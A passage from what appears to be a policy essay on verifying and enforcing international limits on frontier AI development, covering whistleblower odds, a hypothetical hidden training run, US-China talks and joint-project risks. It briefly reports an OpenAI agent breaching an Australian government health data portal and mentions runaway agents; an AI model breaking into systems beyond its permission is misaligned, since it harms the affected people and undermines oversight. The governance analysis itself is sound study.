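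People can also expose projects that technical monitoring misses. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for frontier research, few enough for inspectors to interview and intelligence services to follow. Suppose a secret project employs 500 people, and each has a 0.5% chance of exposing it in a given year. The chance that at least one of them exposes it that year is 92%. If fear of punishment cuts each person's chance to 0.1%, the project's chance of being exposed falls to 39%.

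The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons in 1972 and then secretly built a weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments learned its true scale only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. The treaty had no inspectors, so whistleblowers were nearly the only protection, and they took more than 15 years to appear.

All these methods apply to data centres. They would do much less to control AI in drones and other weapons. *Verification for International AI Governance* warns that detailed rules on such uses face severe political obstacles.

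### A hidden training run

Suppose a government diverts 100,000 H100s to a secret site before signing Plan A. Together, the chips could complete a training run of 5 × 10^26 operations, about the size of the largest in 2025, in a little under five months. With cooling, they would draw about 140 megawatts, enough to power more than 100,000 American homes.

The chipmaker's records would show 100,000 chips that never reached a registered data centre. Officials could blame breakages or smuggling, but that many missing chips would justify a surprise inspection. Satellites might detect the construction and waste heat, though a site next to a hydroelectric dam would have plenty of water for cooling and could hide some of its power use. Several hundred engineers would have to leave their ordinary work without their colleagues asking why. None of these clues is certain to expose the project, but its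 managers would have to hide all of them for months.

A determined state might hide much more. A reader's comment on *Additional research for Plan A* quotes the project's estimate that China could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power if it began a year before the deal and the United States policed the deal competently. The median is equal to 1.5 million H100s, before allowing for the chance that someone detects them. That many chips could complete the run in my example's five months in about ten days. (The project's staff disagreed about these figures and say they are still very uncertain.)

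The AI Futures Project still thinks a hidden project of this size would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, because it would have far less computing power than the legal developers. But Plan A also requires developers to publish their research, which would help a hidden project. The AI Futures Project therefore proposes holding back better algorithms, which spread to everyone, and letting the legal data centres grow, since a hidden project can't copy computing power. Tom Davidson calls the extra chips "dry tinder" because, if the deal collapsed, developers could turn them all to capability research at once, and the race would be faster than before.

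Kokotajlo accepts that danger, and says that without some precaution a renewed race might start with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power. He proposes that both sides be able to destroy the data centres built since the deal, which AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* calls "mutually assured compute destruction". This might deter a government from leaving, but companies would be investing in buildings that another country could legally demolish. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues has a related problem because it leaves existing chips in place. They admit that a country might quit and build superintelligence before others could react.

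### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The American and Chinese governments have started with a far more modest limit, agreeing in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) recounts that their first formal talks on AI, in Switzerland earlier that year, had gone badly. The Americans wanted to discuss runaway AI, but the Chinese delegation treated that as theoretical and turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the American national security adviser, said Chinese officials naturally saw any American proposal for limits as "a trap". The Trump administration showed little interest in continuing the talks until Mythos alarmed both governments in spring 2026.

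After Trump and Xi met in September, their governments published separate accounts, both quoted in ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with another exchange "by November 2026". China's State Council called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and said the exchange would take place "in November 2026". Both governments said the dialogue would cover "risks and benefits", and both announced a channel for reporting incidents. Neither government mentioned limits on development in its account.

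In November Bessent said he also expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. The governments were still developing the alert channel on 12 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026).

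Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA (*US, China plan AI incident channel*) that the US and China would each first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on which were serious enough to pass on to each other. He thinks an agent breaking into another country's websites would likely trigger a report. Australia says an OpenAI agent has already breached one of its government health data portals. A working channel would reduce the risk that Beijing mistakes a runaway American agent for deliberate sabotage.

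Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks September's results may be close to the most the two countries' relations now allow. Scher and colleagues would also begin with transparency and confidence-building measures, so the channel could become the first stage of something larger. Kokotajlo compares what he wants to the Second World War alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union, in which officials who distrusted each other planned together every day. An alert line is far more limited, but it would give both countries a technical staff whose job was to talk to the other side.

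### What China would want in return

China's complaint in 2024 is also the main difficulty with Amodei's plan. If the United States keeps its chip controls whatever China does, China would get no chips in return for slowing down. It would still benefit from a safer world, but it would also get that benefit if it kept racing while American companies slowed down. Fist and colleagues want a longer American lead partly because it would increase American leverage in negotiations, but that leverage is useful only if Washington is willing to trade some of it away.

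The United States could offer to sell China more chips if they went to monitored data centres. China would gain computing power, and American inspectors would learn where much of it was. But China might take the chips and later expel the inspectors, which would leave the American lead shorter. The offer will also be worth less once China can make enough good chips of its own, so if Washington ever means to trade away its export controls, it should do so before then. The Institute for Progress wants American intelligence agencies to learn to monitor computing power in other countries without their consent, which would make any such trade less dangerous.

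Whether an agreement locks in the leader's advantage depends on what it limits. Suppose both countries must halve their rate of progress. The leader then stays just as far ahead in capability, and the follower needs twice as long to reach the leader's present level. A common ceiling removes the lead, because the leader has to wait while the follower catches up. Plan A includes a ceiling for this reason, and expects China to accept because it would otherwise lose the race. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their treaty gives up the American lead. These terms are fairer to China, but they make it harder to persuade Trump to agree.

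Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should first regulate its own companies, which would also slow Chinese developers, and then invite China to match its rules. This puts him closer to Amodei on the next step than their dispute over timing suggests.

Other countries have their own reason to object to Plan A, which would give them data centres, access to the models and a share of the wealth, but hardly any say. India raised a similar objection to the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which let five states keep nuclear weapons and asked everyone else to do without them. It called the treaty discriminatory, never signed and tested a bomb in 1974. India or the Gulf states might accept Plan A if the benefits were large, but they might also remember how quickly the Commerce Department cut off foreign users of Claude in June.

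### Who would punish a violator?

Scher and colleagues would begin with diplomacy and sanctions and, if those failed, allow members to disrupt a project by other means. Force might work against a small state with one data centre, but even there it could backfire. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Iraq responded by expanding a secret nuclear weapons programme, which international inspectors failed to find before the 1991 Gulf War.

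Nobody could safely use force against the United States or China, so if one of them broke an agreement to limit AI development, the other's main threat would be to start racing again. That threat is believable because the injured side would want to race anyway, but it works only if the cheater hasn't already got too far ahead. An agreement would therefore depend more on early detection than on harsh punishment. It would resemble the mutual sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues describe, with the advantage that both sides would have agreed beforehand on what counted as a violation.

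Honest disagreements will be the harder cases. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A explains in detail how each country would see the other's chips but has no procedure for making decisions. American experts might think models are safe enough to raise the ceiling while Chinese experts do not. If both countries must consent, either can block progress indefinitely, and the frustrated side may leave. If either can go ahead alone, the ceiling does not constrain them. Friedman adds that monitoring cannot remove the need for trust, because the two countries would still have to trust whoever classified the research and settled disputes.

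### A joint project could become the danger

A joint project avoids some of these disputes by putting the work under one management. But if only that project were allowed to build the most capable AI, it would have the decisive advantage that the other designs are meant to keep anyone from gaining. It would also have no rivals to keep it careful.

Intelsat's history shows why the division of votes matters. The American company Comsat managed the organisation at first and held about 61% of it, so the United States could win any simple-majority vote. A permanent agreement in 1973 limited every member to 40%. The Soviet Union stayed out and helped to found a rival network, Intersputnik, in 1971. Having two satellite networks did little harm, but two blocs racing to superintelligence would recreate the race among developers with governments in charge. China could reasonably see an American-led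 AI project as the bid for dominance that *The Manhattan Trap* warns about, even if many allies joined it.

China's membership would remove that threat but would mean sharing the most sensitive technology with a rival. The members could divide control of the models' weights so that nobody could run them unless several governments agreed. This would make it harder for one member, or the project's director, to seize the models, but it would not stop the members from jointly using them against their own citizens or non-member countries. Plan A leaves development to dozens of companies in several countries partly to avoid this concentration of power, but this creates many more sites to inspect. Scher and colleagues would allow a globally monitored project only after alignment researchers had a record of success over many years, when there would be less reason to hurry and less to fear from the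 model itself.
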